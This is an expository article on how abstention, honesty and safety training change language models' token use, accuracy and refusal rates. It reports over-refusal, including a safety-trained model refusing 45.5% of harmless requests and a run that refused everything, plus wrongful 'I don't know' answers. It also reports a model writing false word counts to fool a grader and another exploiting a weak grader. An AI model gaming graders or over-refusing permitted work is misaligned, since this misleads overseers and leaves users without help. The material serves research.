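| DeepSeek 7B | 21.1% and 73.9% | 4,878 and 2,247 | 3,169 and 3,001 | 69.7% and 67.3% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 16.9% and 60.9% | 5,088 and 2,419 | 3,446 and 3,151 | 62.0% and 60.9% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 37.0% and 74.3% | 3,820 and 2,621 | 2,671 and 2,541 | 70.4% and 68.0% |
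| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% and 75.3% | 4,411 and 2,912 | 4,245 and 3,875 | 60.9% and 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% and 78.2% | 3,713 and 2,311 | 3,768 and 3,528 | 66.6% and 65.0% |

Liu and colleagues put the average saving on unanswerable questions at 30–50%. An exception is the 14B DeepSeek model on the easier UMWP problems. The model already wrote only 539 tokens per unanswerable problem, and the intervention raised that to 606.

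A rule that only stops the reasoning can save tokens by making the model guess sooner. With early exit alone, Qwen3-8B rarely ran out of tokens, but it invented an answer to 30% of the unanswerable problems, up from 17% without any intervention. Adding the instruction lowered the share to 12%.

Other methods sometimes use fewer tokens than an honesty intervention. DEER, which stops reasoning early when the model is confident in a trial answer, cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 57% on unanswerable problems and 53% on answerable ones. It also raised abstention to 63% and accuracy to 64%. On the DeepSeek models, DEER saved less on unanswerable problems and improved abstention much less.

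Comparisons like these need several measures, because a model that says "I don't know" to everything would abstain on every unanswerable question and use very few tokens. *SOMA* (2026), which uses a fast model to monitor a reasoning model, reports all the relevant ones: abstention, accuracy on answerable questions, wrongful abstention, and tokens, including those the monitoring method generates.

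### What the saving is worth overall

If 20 of every 100 questions are unanswerable and take 8,000 tokens each, while the other 80 take 4,000 each, the total is 480,000 tokens. Halving the tokens on the unanswerable questions saves 80,000, or about 17%. If only two questions in 100 are unanswerable, the same improvement saves about 2%. Half the questions in the SUM and UMWP tests are unanswerable, so their averages are a poor guide to the saving in ordinary use.

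Wrongful abstention can cancel the benefit. Suppose the model solves 64 of the 80 answerable questions, using 7,500 tokens per correct answer before the improvement and 6,250 after it. If it also begins to say "I don't know" to 11 of those 64, after reasoning for as long as before, it uses about 7,550 tokens per correct answer, slightly more than it did originally. This measure does not include the value of a justified "I don't know", which a user may well prefer to a confident mistake.

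### Training for "I don't know"

Yang and colleagues' method, BARREL, trains a model to admit when it doesn't know a fact. The researchers first ask the model each question many times and treat the question as known if any answer is right. GPT-4 then writes example reasoning traces in which it compares several candidate answers and either chooses the best-supported one or concludes that the evidence is too weak. The researchers train the model to imitate these traces, then train it with GRPO using a reward of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

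An answer with a probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, and "I don't know" earns −0.5, so the model should answer whenever p is above 25%. When "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining. Abstention was also rare when the team used the BARREL reward without the example traces, with the 8B DeepSeek model saying "I don't know" to only 3% of questions.

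The table shows the effect on three sets of factual questions. Tokens per correct answer are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | "I don't know" after training | Average tokens | Tokens per correct answer | Accuracy with plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 28.1% and 40.7% | 29.7% | 522 and 455 | about 1,860 and 1,120 | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.1% and 28.3% | 46.2% | 458 and 429 | about 2,530 and 1,520 | 28.7% |
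| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% and 50.5% | 29.9% | 676 and 433 | about 1,610 and 860 | 50.6% |

All three models used 40–47% fewer tokens per correct answer after BARREL, but training them to admit ignorance may explain little of that drop. Plain GRPO, which doesn't reward "I don't know", raised accuracy by at least as much. Yang and colleagues don't report its response lengths. If plain GRPO had left the 8B DeepSeek model's responses at 522 tokens, that model would have used about 1,110 tokens per correct answer, almost exactly what it used after BARREL.

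The example traces probably explain much of the change in length. After imitating them, and before any reinforcement learning, all three models averaged between 476 and 489 tokens, regardless of their original length. The 7B DeepSeek model's average increased.

BARREL evened out the lengths of right and wrong answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers averaged 826 tokens and its right ones 477. After training, they averaged 430 and 414. This fits the idea that honesty can save tokens on failures, but the model doesn't reach "I don't know" quickly. If the figure for wrong answers excludes abstentions, the overall average implies that Qwen3-8B spent about 470 tokens on each abstention, more than on an answer. It learned from example traces in which the model works through several candidates before giving up.

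Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of about 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable mathematics problems. On an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 points for answering "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. On an answerable problem, it earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for "I don't know". It also earns a point for using the correct format.

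| Version | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions | Wrongful "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Without the penalty for wrongful "I don't know" | 82.4% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| Without unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the starting model. But it was about ten points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions, and it declined to answer a fifth of the questions it should have answered. If responses were equally long, the lower accuracy would mean 18% more tokens per correct answer.

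Average response length rose slightly at the start of reinforcement learning and then fell steadily. The fall may have come from abstention or from plain GRPO, which tends to shorten some models' responses. A length curve for the version without unanswerable questions would help tell these two causes apart.

### Rewarding the model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked whether a reward for efficient reasoning would make models better at abstaining. Their reward, SURE, is

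0.5 + 0.5c − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here c is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A separate language model finds that sentence. If there is no such sentence, the last term is zero.

If a model identifies the gap in sentence 10 but continues to sentence 40 before correctly abstaining, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it abstains at sentence 12 instead, it scores about 0.92. A correct response always scores above 0.5, the upper limit for a wrong one, so brevity can't make up for a wrong response.

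One drawback of the formula is that a wrong answer earns the full 0.5 if its trace never mentions missing information, but less if the trace mentions it and continues. When every attempt at an unanswerable question ends in a guess, GRPO will therefore favour the attempts that expressed no doubt. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the first mention stayed at about the same place in the smaller models and moved earlier in the largest.

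The team trained three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion on about 60% unanswerable questions and 40% answerable ones. They compared SURE with two other rewards. The first was c alone, which rewards right answers and justified abstentions regardless of length. The second added an ordinary length penalty to c. The table's abstention column shows results for the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises.

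| Training | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Tokens on answerable questions | Abstention | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 1,261 | 1,055 | 69% | – |
| Right answers and justified abstentions only | 1,170 | 1,068 | 85% | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | 77% | −3 points |
| With a length penalty | 243 | 275 | 84% | −9 points |

SURE cut tokens by 53% on unanswerable questions and 35% on answerable ones. Abstention across all the tests rose by about 15 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and by 17.5 according to its results section.

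The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's title that efficient reasoning improves abstention. Rewarding right answers and justified abstentions alone raised abstention from 69% to 85%, and adding the efficiency term lowered it to 77%. On altered grade-school problems, the four models averaged 71% without the term and 69% with it. SURE models answered slightly more of the answerable AbstentionBench questions correctly (72% compared with 69%), so the term may have made them less cautious overall.

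The same experiment comes closest to a fair test of whether honesty training reduces token use, because all the runs had the same starting models, questions and 4,096-token limit. Without an efficiency term, honesty training shortened reasoning by 7% on unanswerable questions and lengthened it by 1% on answerable ones. If 20 of every 100 questions were unanswerable, that would save less than 1% of tokens overall, whereas SURE would save 39%. The effect might be larger in models that reason for longer, or if the prompt didn't already tell the model to stop when information is missing.

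Models trained with SURE were also more able to lengthen their reasoning on request than models trained with the length penalty. When a prompt stressed that the task was important and asked for detailed reasoning, the smaller SURE models added an average of 354 tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with 103 for the length-penalty models.

Wrongful abstention remained common. On held-out questions from the training data, the SURE version of Qwen3-4B abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly on 18% of the answerable ones. With the steering method of Liu and colleagues, the original model abstained on 79% and 33%, respectively. It also abstained on 79% of the unanswerable questions without steering, probably mostly because of the prompt. The comparison omits the original model's rate of wrongful abstention without steering, so it is unclear whether SURE made the model abstain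 too often or the original model already did.

### Confessions

Other honesty methods require the model to write more. Abstain-R1 has to explain what is missing, and RLCR's analysis of doubts accounted for most of its extra tokens. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that adds a second output.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, including unstated ones, and judges whether it met each of them. It also reports anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to a broken rule does not lower that reward.

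In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to convince the grader, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not followed the instruction.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. If it misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. Most of these failures seem to have come from honest confusion, for instance about ambiguous instructions.

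OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool. As the model learned to exploit the grader, its answers got worse but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. This was apparently because admitting the exploit was easier than inventing a convincing cover story.

A confession comes after the answer, so it can't shorten the reasoning it reports on. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures for how long confessions are. A confession's length probably depends more on the number of instructions than on the difficulty of the task, because the model has to assess each instruction separately. A 400-token confession would add 4% to a 10,000-token response but double the length of a 400-token chat reply. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought, so they don't require long reasoning.

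The developer can also request confessions for only some responses. A 400-token confession for one response in 20 would add an average of 20 tokens per response, and that sample may be enough to estimate how often a model cuts corners. But catching a particular failure requires a confession for that response, and correcting it usually takes a second attempt.

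## Safety training and its token costs

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests while still helping with ordinary ones, can make reasoning longer or shorter. In the most direct measurement, three safety methods cut Qwen3-8B's token use on graduate-level science questions by 32–54%. Two of the three also lowered its accuracy, and one of them made the larger Qwen3-32B write more. Small models trained to reason about safety before every answer use up to 300 extra tokens even on harmless questions. In several open models, most of this reasoning has little effect on whether the model refuses, although there is some evidence that it helps with unclear requests.

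### Where each method adds or removes tokens

The simplest method is refusal training, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with short refusals. It saves tokens on those requests, because a one-sentence refusal replaces an answer that may take a page.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The training has five steps:

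1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each training request, it puts the relevant rules into the prompt, and the model writes a trace and an answer that refer to them.
3. A reward model with access to the rules filters out poor responses, and OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts.
4. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on these examples, so it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
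5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the responses.

The method saves input tokens, because the rules don't have to be in every prompt, but it adds reasoning tokens, because the model writes about the rules in its trace. Suppose the rules are 1,500 tokens long and an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, as it does for GPT-6.2 Astra. Leaving the rules out of the prompt then saves the price of 300 reasoning tokens per request.

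SafeChain and STAR-1 are datasets of safe reasoning traces for a model to imitate. For SafeChain, DeepSeek's 70B distilled model answered each of 50,000 requests five times. SafeChain includes a request only if a classifier judged all five responses safe, which left about 40,000 examples. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, selected from 41,000, in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons from a written policy for the type of request. Neither method sets a length for the reasoning. Whether training on these datasets adds or removes tokens probably depends on how long the example traces are compared with the model's own.

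SafePath trains a model to begin every trace with the same eight tokens, "Let's think about safety first", and leaves the rest of the trace alone. In theory, this method adds safety reasoning with the fewest extra tokens.

*EASE*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, limits safety reasoning to the requests that seem to need it. They first train a small model to reason about safety, much as in deliberative alignment. They then look for harmful requests, usually disguised ones, that the model did not refuse before this training. Finally, they fine-tune the model on 1,500 of those requests with reasoning, together with 1,750 ordinary tasks and 1,000 plainly harmful requests that have direct answers. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is not a reasoning model. HellaSwag is a test of common sense, and the deliberative alignment row is the team's own version of OpenAI's method.

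| Training | HellaSwag tokens | HellaSwag accuracy | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens on plainly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 60.3% | 193 | 63.8% | 67 |
| Refusal training | 30 | 58.3% | 188 | 63.0% | 24 |
| Deliberative alignment | 317 | 59.3% | 337 | 62.7% | 308 |
| EASE | 31 | 59.4% | 225 | 64.3% | 44 |

Deliberative alignment raised tokens per correct answer on HellaSwag from about 48 to 534, because the model reasoned about safety even when the task was only to pick the most likely ending to a passage. The relative increase is so large partly because the model wrote very little without this training. An extra 288 tokens would lengthen a 10,000-token trace by about 3%.

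EASE avoided nearly all of this. If one request in 50 sets off 300 tokens of safety reasoning, that reasoning adds an average of 6 tokens per request instead of 300. The reduction seems to come from the direct answers in the last step. When the team chose the reasoning examples at random instead of targeting the model's weak points, HellaSwag responses were just as short (32 tokens), but the model was less safe.

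After training with EASE, the model did no safety reasoning on ordinary questions, yet its GSM8K responses were 16% longer than before. Fine-tuning can therefore change response length for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the style of the example answers, which complicates any comparison of response lengths before and after safety training.

### Token counts on science and mathematics

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied several of these methods to Qwen3 models and counted tokens on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. They also tested their own methods, including Safety Backtrack, which trains the model to add a self-check at the end of its reasoning. Tokens per correct answer are calculated from the other figures.

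| Model and training | GPQA tokens | GPQA accuracy | Tokens per correct answer | AIME tokens | AIME accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 7,554 | 57.3% | about 13,200 | 14,895 | 77.5% | about 19,200 |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 3,449 | 57.3% | about 6,000 | 12,338 | 71.3% | about 17,300 |
| Qwen3-8B, SafePath | 4,869 | 55.6% | about 8,800 | 11,817 | 67.9% | about 17,400 |
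| Qwen3-8B, SafeChain | 5,105 | 52.3% | about 9,800 | 12,533 | 66.3% | about 18,900 |
| Qwen3-8B, Safety Backtrack | 6,540 | 54.3% | about 12,000 | 14,882 | 77.5% | about 19,200 |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 5,151 | 65.7% | about 7,800 | 12,634 | 81.7% | about 15,500 |
| Qwen3-32B, STAR-1 | 3,564 | 54.6% | about 6,500 | 11,863 | 72.9% | about 16,300 |
| Qwen3-32B, SafePath | 3,926 | 62.4% | about 6,300 | 10,200 | 70.3% | about 14,500 |
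| Qwen3-32B, SafeChain | 5,589 | 54.3% | about 10,300 | 11,198 | 71.7% | about 15,600 |
| Qwen3-32B, Safety Backtrack | 6,452 | 61.6% | about 10,500 | 12,319 | 77.1% | about 16,000 |

The best evidence that safer models use fewer tokens is STAR-1 training on Qwen3-8B, which more than halved GPQA tokens at the same accuracy. But on AIME, the same trained model used only 17% fewer tokens and was six points less accurate. On Qwen3-32B, STAR-1 reduced GPQA tokens by 31%, but accuracy fell 11 points.

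Safety Backtrack lengthened Qwen3-32B's GPQA responses by 25% and lowered accuracy by four points. Mao and colleagues describe its token counts as comparable to the original model's, which is true on AIME but not on GPQA. SafeChain lengthened Qwen3-32B's GPQA responses by 9% and lowered accuracy by 11 points. On Qwen3-14B, all four methods reduced both total tokens and tokens per correct answer on both tests, but accuracy fell by up to about eight points.

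GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and AIME has 30, so a drop of two or three points could be chance. SafeChain and another method, SafeKey, also have identical accuracy on both tests with Qwen3-32B, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

The same method can shorten one model's responses and lengthen another's because the starting lengths differ. On GPQA, SafeChain training reduced the 8B model's average response from 7,554 to 5,105 tokens and the 14B model's from 5,585 to 4,688, but increased the 32B model's from 5,151 to 5,589. The trained models ended up at roughly the same length despite different starting lengths, as did the models that imitated BARREL's example traces. This suggests that the models copied the style of the examples.

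Safety may thus have little to do with the savings. To find out, researchers could fine-tune the same model on an equal number of harmless traces of the same length. If its responses to GPQA questions got equally short, the cause would be imitation, and a developer could get the savings without safety training. Mao and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this test. Imitation is a weaker explanation for SafePath's savings, since SafePath adds eight tokens to each trace but cut the total in the table by 19% to 36%.

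### More efficient or only weaker

The loss of reasoning ability from safety training is called the safety tax, after the paper *Safety Tax* (2025). In it, Huang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests from either SafeChain or their own DirectRefusal set, which pairs each request with a short, fixed piece of thinking and an immediate refusal. The table below gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500. Its last column shows how much shorter responses would have to become to keep tokens per correct answer unchanged.

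| Model | Accuracy | Harmful requests answered | Shortening needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model that s1.1 was built from | 40.8% | 16.7% | – |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% | – |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% | 11% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% | 49% |

The break-even figure is

1 − accuracy after / accuracy before

By this rule, Qwen3-32B's AIME responses had to become 11% shorter after STAR-1 training for the model to stay as efficient as before. They became only 6% shorter, so the model became less efficient. With SafePath, the required reduction was 14% and the actual reduction was 19%, so the model became more efficient.

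Breaking even on tokens per correct answer is a low standard, because turning thinking off can also lower that number when the model no longer works through hard problems. A better comparison is with methods designed to save tokens. DTSR's early exit cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 32% across five tests and lowered accuracy by about one point, while SafeChain cut token use by 16% on AIME and lowered accuracy by 11 points. Most of these safety methods are poor ways to save compute because they remove useful reasoning along with the unnecessary reasoning.

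Two further results suggest that some models became weaker after safety training. After SafePath, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.6% to 60.4%, a much bigger loss than on the harder AIME problems. This odd pattern may come from a fault in how the model formatted its answers, but it can't be a gain in efficiency. DirectRefusal more than undid the benefit of s1.1's reasoning training, leaving the model less accurate than the chat model it was built from.

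Huang and colleagues also give a small example in which SafeChain brought no benefit. They asked what "the f word" is in Spanish, which they count as a harmful question. The original s1.1 reasoned for more than 700 words and found a suitable word. The safety-trained version didn't refuse, but it also failed to answer correctly.

The size of the safety tax depends on how well the training examples match the model. DeepSeek's 32B distilled model lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, whereas s1.1 lost seven. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's traces. But the DeepSeek model's safety also improved less, with its rate of harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The length of the examples may matter too. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence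 that shorter safety traces balance safety and reasoning better. That can't hold at every length, since DirectRefusal had the shortest traces and harmed reasoning the most.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported a way to remove the tax. They define it as

max(0, reasoning performance before − reasoning performance after)

The method uses reinforcement learning to train a model on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step, it calculates the change to the model's weights that would most improve safety and the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that opposes the reasoning change. For instance, if the reasoning change is (1, 0) and the safety change is (−0.5, 1), the method replaces the safety change with (0, 1).

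Sun and colleagues report that models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters became safer and made fewer unnecessary refusals without losing general reasoning ability. The additional training on mathematics and code may account for part of this. Their definition of the safety tax doesn't count tokens, so a model that kept its accuracy by writing twice as much would have no safety tax. Under Leike's measure, which counts the extra compute needed to match the old performance, the tax would be 100%.

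### Whether the decision comes before the reasoning

Safety reasoning is worth the tokens it uses if it improves decisions about what to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether it does in four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They collected responses to harmful and harmless prompts and counted a final answer as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labeled it as one.

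They then trained a probe to predict whether each model would eventually refuse. The probe used the model's hidden state at the first token of its thinking, before the model had written any visible reasoning. The researchers tested it only on prompts left out of its training.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76–88%. The first word predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal state. Probes at earlier positions showed that the signal rises sharply at the very end of the user's prompt.

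Many requests are plainly harmful or harmless, so early prediction doesn't prove that reasoning is useless. Ri and colleagues therefore ran three more tests.

For the first, they cut traces after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and generated eight final answers from each unfinished trace. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q)

The disagreement score is 0 when all eight decisions agree, 0.44 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model, so more than half of the unfinished traces must have led to eight identical decisions. The average fell further as the traces got longer.

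Each model was also tested with thinking on and off, using 32 responses to each prompt in each mode. The majority decision to comply or refuse was the same in both modes for 70–97% of prompts. Thinking did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking on, three of the models complied more often with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

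In the last test, the researchers looked for sentences that change the outcome. Three other language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched direction at least once. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 final answers from the trace before it and 100 from the trace after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the final answers already agreed. The switches that had an effect nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does occur but is rare.

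When a model complies, it also uses its trace to work out the answer, so these results don't mean that 80% of every trace is wasted. When it is going to refuse, it has little else to work out, so a system could stop the reasoning early. The total saving would be small, because if 1% of requests end in refusal and their traces are of average length, cutting 80% of those traces saves about 0.8% of reasoning tokens. Stopping early would also preserve the model's mistakes.

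Ri and colleagues then tested models trained with several safety methods. STAR-1 reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 6.0% to 45.5%. A version of SafePath that inserts the safety opening without training reduced harmful answers to 68.2% and raised unnecessary refusals to 13.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 instead raised harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7% and reduced unnecessary refusals from 44.9% to 14.8%.

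Counting refusals makes STAR-1 on Qwen3-8B, the most promising case in the token counts, look less efficient. After STAR-1 training, the model answered 54.5% of the harmless prompts in this test, down from 94%. If its responses stayed the same length, it would use 72% more tokens per useful answer. Shorter refusals would reduce that figure, but users would still need to ask again or go elsewhere. These prompts were chosen to make models refuse, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

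### Safety at fixed reasoning lengths

Another way to test safety reasoning is to set its length and see whether safety changes. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from L1, a family of reasoning models trained to follow a requested length. They added a phrase such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each SafeChain request, varying the number up to 4,000. They then used reinforcement learning to reward safe answers and penalize missing the requested length.

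The team tested the trained models at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens on 60 harmful requests from StrongReject. Responses were safer at longer lengths, and at 512 tokens about 40% of one model's responses were safe. With 60 requests, a difference of several points between two lengths could be due to chance, but the general trend appeared in both the 1.5B and 8B models.

Compute did not always rise in proportion to the number of tokens. Storing the 1.5B model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 made it faster. The 8-bit version with 2,048 tokens took 19.1 seconds and was about as safe as the 16-bit version with 1,024 tokens, which took 14.9 seconds.

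Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, found the reverse in models without this safety training. They made the models answer immediately by closing the thinking phase before it began. The table compares refusals of StrongReject requests and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, with and without thinking | MMLU-Pro accuracy, with and without thinking |
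|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.0% and 88.5% | 58.1% and 44.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 49.4% and 64.8% | 43.8% and 48.4% |
| DeepSeek 70B (distilled) | 89.2% and 99.2% | 71.6% and 41.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.0% and 98.3% | 72.9% and 48.2% |

Skipping the reasoning made all four models refuse more harmful requests and use far fewer tokens, but three of them lost at least 14 points on MMLU-Pro. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the models also refused more harmless requests. If the models did, part of the apparent safety gain would come from refusing requests indiscriminately.

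Longer thinking was also associated with less safe responses to individual requests. OpenThinker-32B's reasoning traces averaged 1,144 tokens when its responses were safer than those of the chat model it was trained from, and 2,054 tokens when they were less safe. Compliance may be the cause of the longer traces, since complying with a request takes more planning than refusing it.

The two experiments can both be right. A model trained only on mathematics and code uses its trace to solve whatever problem the user sets, including a harmful one. The L1 models had learned to use their traces to produce safe answers, so cutting the trace removed reasoning they relied on. Whether, and how much, extra reasoning tokens make a model safer therefore depends on its training.

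### The case for deliberating on unclear requests

The strongest argument for safety reasoning is that it helps a model judge requests that could be innocent or harmful. OpenAI argues that a model without time to think will answer some harmful borderline requests and refuse some harmless ones, and that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment trains the model on the rules themselves and has it reason about them before answering. OpenAI reports that o1 gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 and refused fewer harmless requests.

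If a model only becomes more cautious, it gives fewer harmful answers and makes more unnecessary refusals, so a drop in both suggests better judgement. However, o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training, and comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning about the rules. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) has the same limitation. Of the 32 models in the study, the three that best resisted adversarial prompts were reasoning models, but they also differed from the others in their data and training.

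Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, provide a more controlled comparison. Their method, TARS, uses no written rules. They lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then used GRPO on a mixture of harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and ambiguous prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. The reward depends on the answer's safety for harmful prompts and on its helpfulness for the others, so refusing an ambiguous prompt earns little.

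TARS models reasoned for longer on ambiguous prompts than on clear ones. They also balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than models trained on the same prompts, with similar training compute, using imitation, DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning. This supports the claim that deliberation can improve results enough to justify the tokens it uses, and that a model can learn to use them mainly where they help.

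When the team trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly levelled off and responses became much shorter. The model had learned to refuse with almost no reasoning, and it refused harmless and ambiguous requests too. Token counts alone would have made this failed run look efficient. When training also included harmless prompts, the model kept reasoning, because a helpful answer takes more work than a refusal.

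The extra text in the longer traces on ambiguous prompts may not improve the model's decisions. One could test this by cutting those traces short and checking whether the decisions get worse, as Ri and colleagues did with other models. Many of their harmless prompts looked harmful, but later reasoning still seldom changed the outcome.

Kim and Kumar, who both worked on TARS, later reached a similar view of current models. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes safety reasoning as often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and found that the models rarely considered possible harmful answers in their reasoning traces. When they did, their final answers tended to become harmful as well. In mathematics, by contrast, a model can follow a wrong idea and then correct the mistake.

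Their method, SEAR, tries to teach the same kind of recovery. On harmful prompts, it uses a classifier that scores text for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is

min(harmfulness of the reasoning, 0.3) + (1 − harmfulness of the answer)

A safe answer earns a reward of 1 if the reasoning before it was entirely harmless, and up to 1.3 if the reasoning explored the harmful reading of the request. A model that has examined this reading should be better able to tell whether the user meant it. Applying the combined reward to every token made the reasoning steadily more harmful and worsened answers to harmless prompts. Training became stable when the first term of the reward applied only to the reasoning tokens and the second only to the answer tokens.

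Kim and Kumar report that the resulting 1.5B model balances safety against unnecessary refusals better than the TARS model of the same size, and about as well as a 7B TARS model. A 7B model needs almost five times as much compute per token, so the smaller model could write four times as many tokens and still use less compute. But SEAR's reward doesn't limit length, and exploring a harmful reading takes tokens even when the request is plainly dangerous and a one-line refusal would do.

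## Training models to keep to the task

A model keeps to its task if it follows the user's constraints, ignores irrelevant material, and acts once more thinking would help little. One stage of Nemotron-Cascade's training, which rewarded following instructions exactly, is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether this saves tokens. It shortened one model's reasoning on programming problems by 20% and lowered accuracy by half a point. However, the model's thinking was turned off during this stage, so it may just have learned to write less. Two other experiments show that distraction and indecision can waste compute, but neither trained a model to avoid them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra strays from its tasks less often than its predecessor and uses fewer tokens, but OpenAI also trained it directly to save tokens.

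### What staying on task could save

Software can check constraints such as a word limit, so researchers can report how often a model meets them. To measure distraction, they add irrelevant text to an easy question and see how accuracy changes. For agents, they count completed tasks and what the attempts cost. A model can meet every constraint and still use thousands of tokens rechecking them, so researchers need to report token counts alongside compliance and accuracy scores.

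Suppose an agent needs 20,000 tokens for a task but digresses on one task in five, using another 15,000 tokens, so it averages 23,000 tokens per task. Training then teaches it to restate its goal at each of 40 steps, using 50 tokens a time, which adds 2,000 tokens to every task. The average falls to 22,000 if this prevents every digression, but rises to 23,500 if it prevents only half. Training a model to keep to the task saves tokens when digressions are common or long, or when the model can avoid them without writing reminders.

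### Rewarding exact obedience

RLHF had left the Nemotron-Cascade models much worse at following exact instructions, so Wang and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning to correct this. Its prompts combine ordinary requests with constraints that software can check, sometimes as many as ten. The software checks only those constraints, so a badly written summary gets full marks if it meets a 300-word limit. In early experiments, training on this check alone made the models' answers less helpful.

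For the dedicated thinking models, the team therefore combined the check with the reward model from RLHF. A response that breaks the instructions earns 0, and one that follows them earns

1 + σ(z)

where z is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations from the average for the same prompt. An obedient response one standard deviation above the average earns 1.73, and an obedient one equally far below it earns 1.27. Quality separates the obedient responses, but it can't make up for disobedience.

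The team used a different solution for the unified model, which can answer with or without thinking. They trained it at this stage only with thinking off, expecting it to write fewer poor responses that exploit the check. Its instruction following improved with thinking on as well, reaching 85.3% on IFEval.

The table shows scores before the stage, after it, and at the end of all training. The unified model's IFEval scores are with thinking off, and all the other scores are with thinking on.

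| Test | Unified 8B, before | After | Final | Thinking 8B, before | After | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 50.1% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 45.5% | 83.3% | 83.7% |
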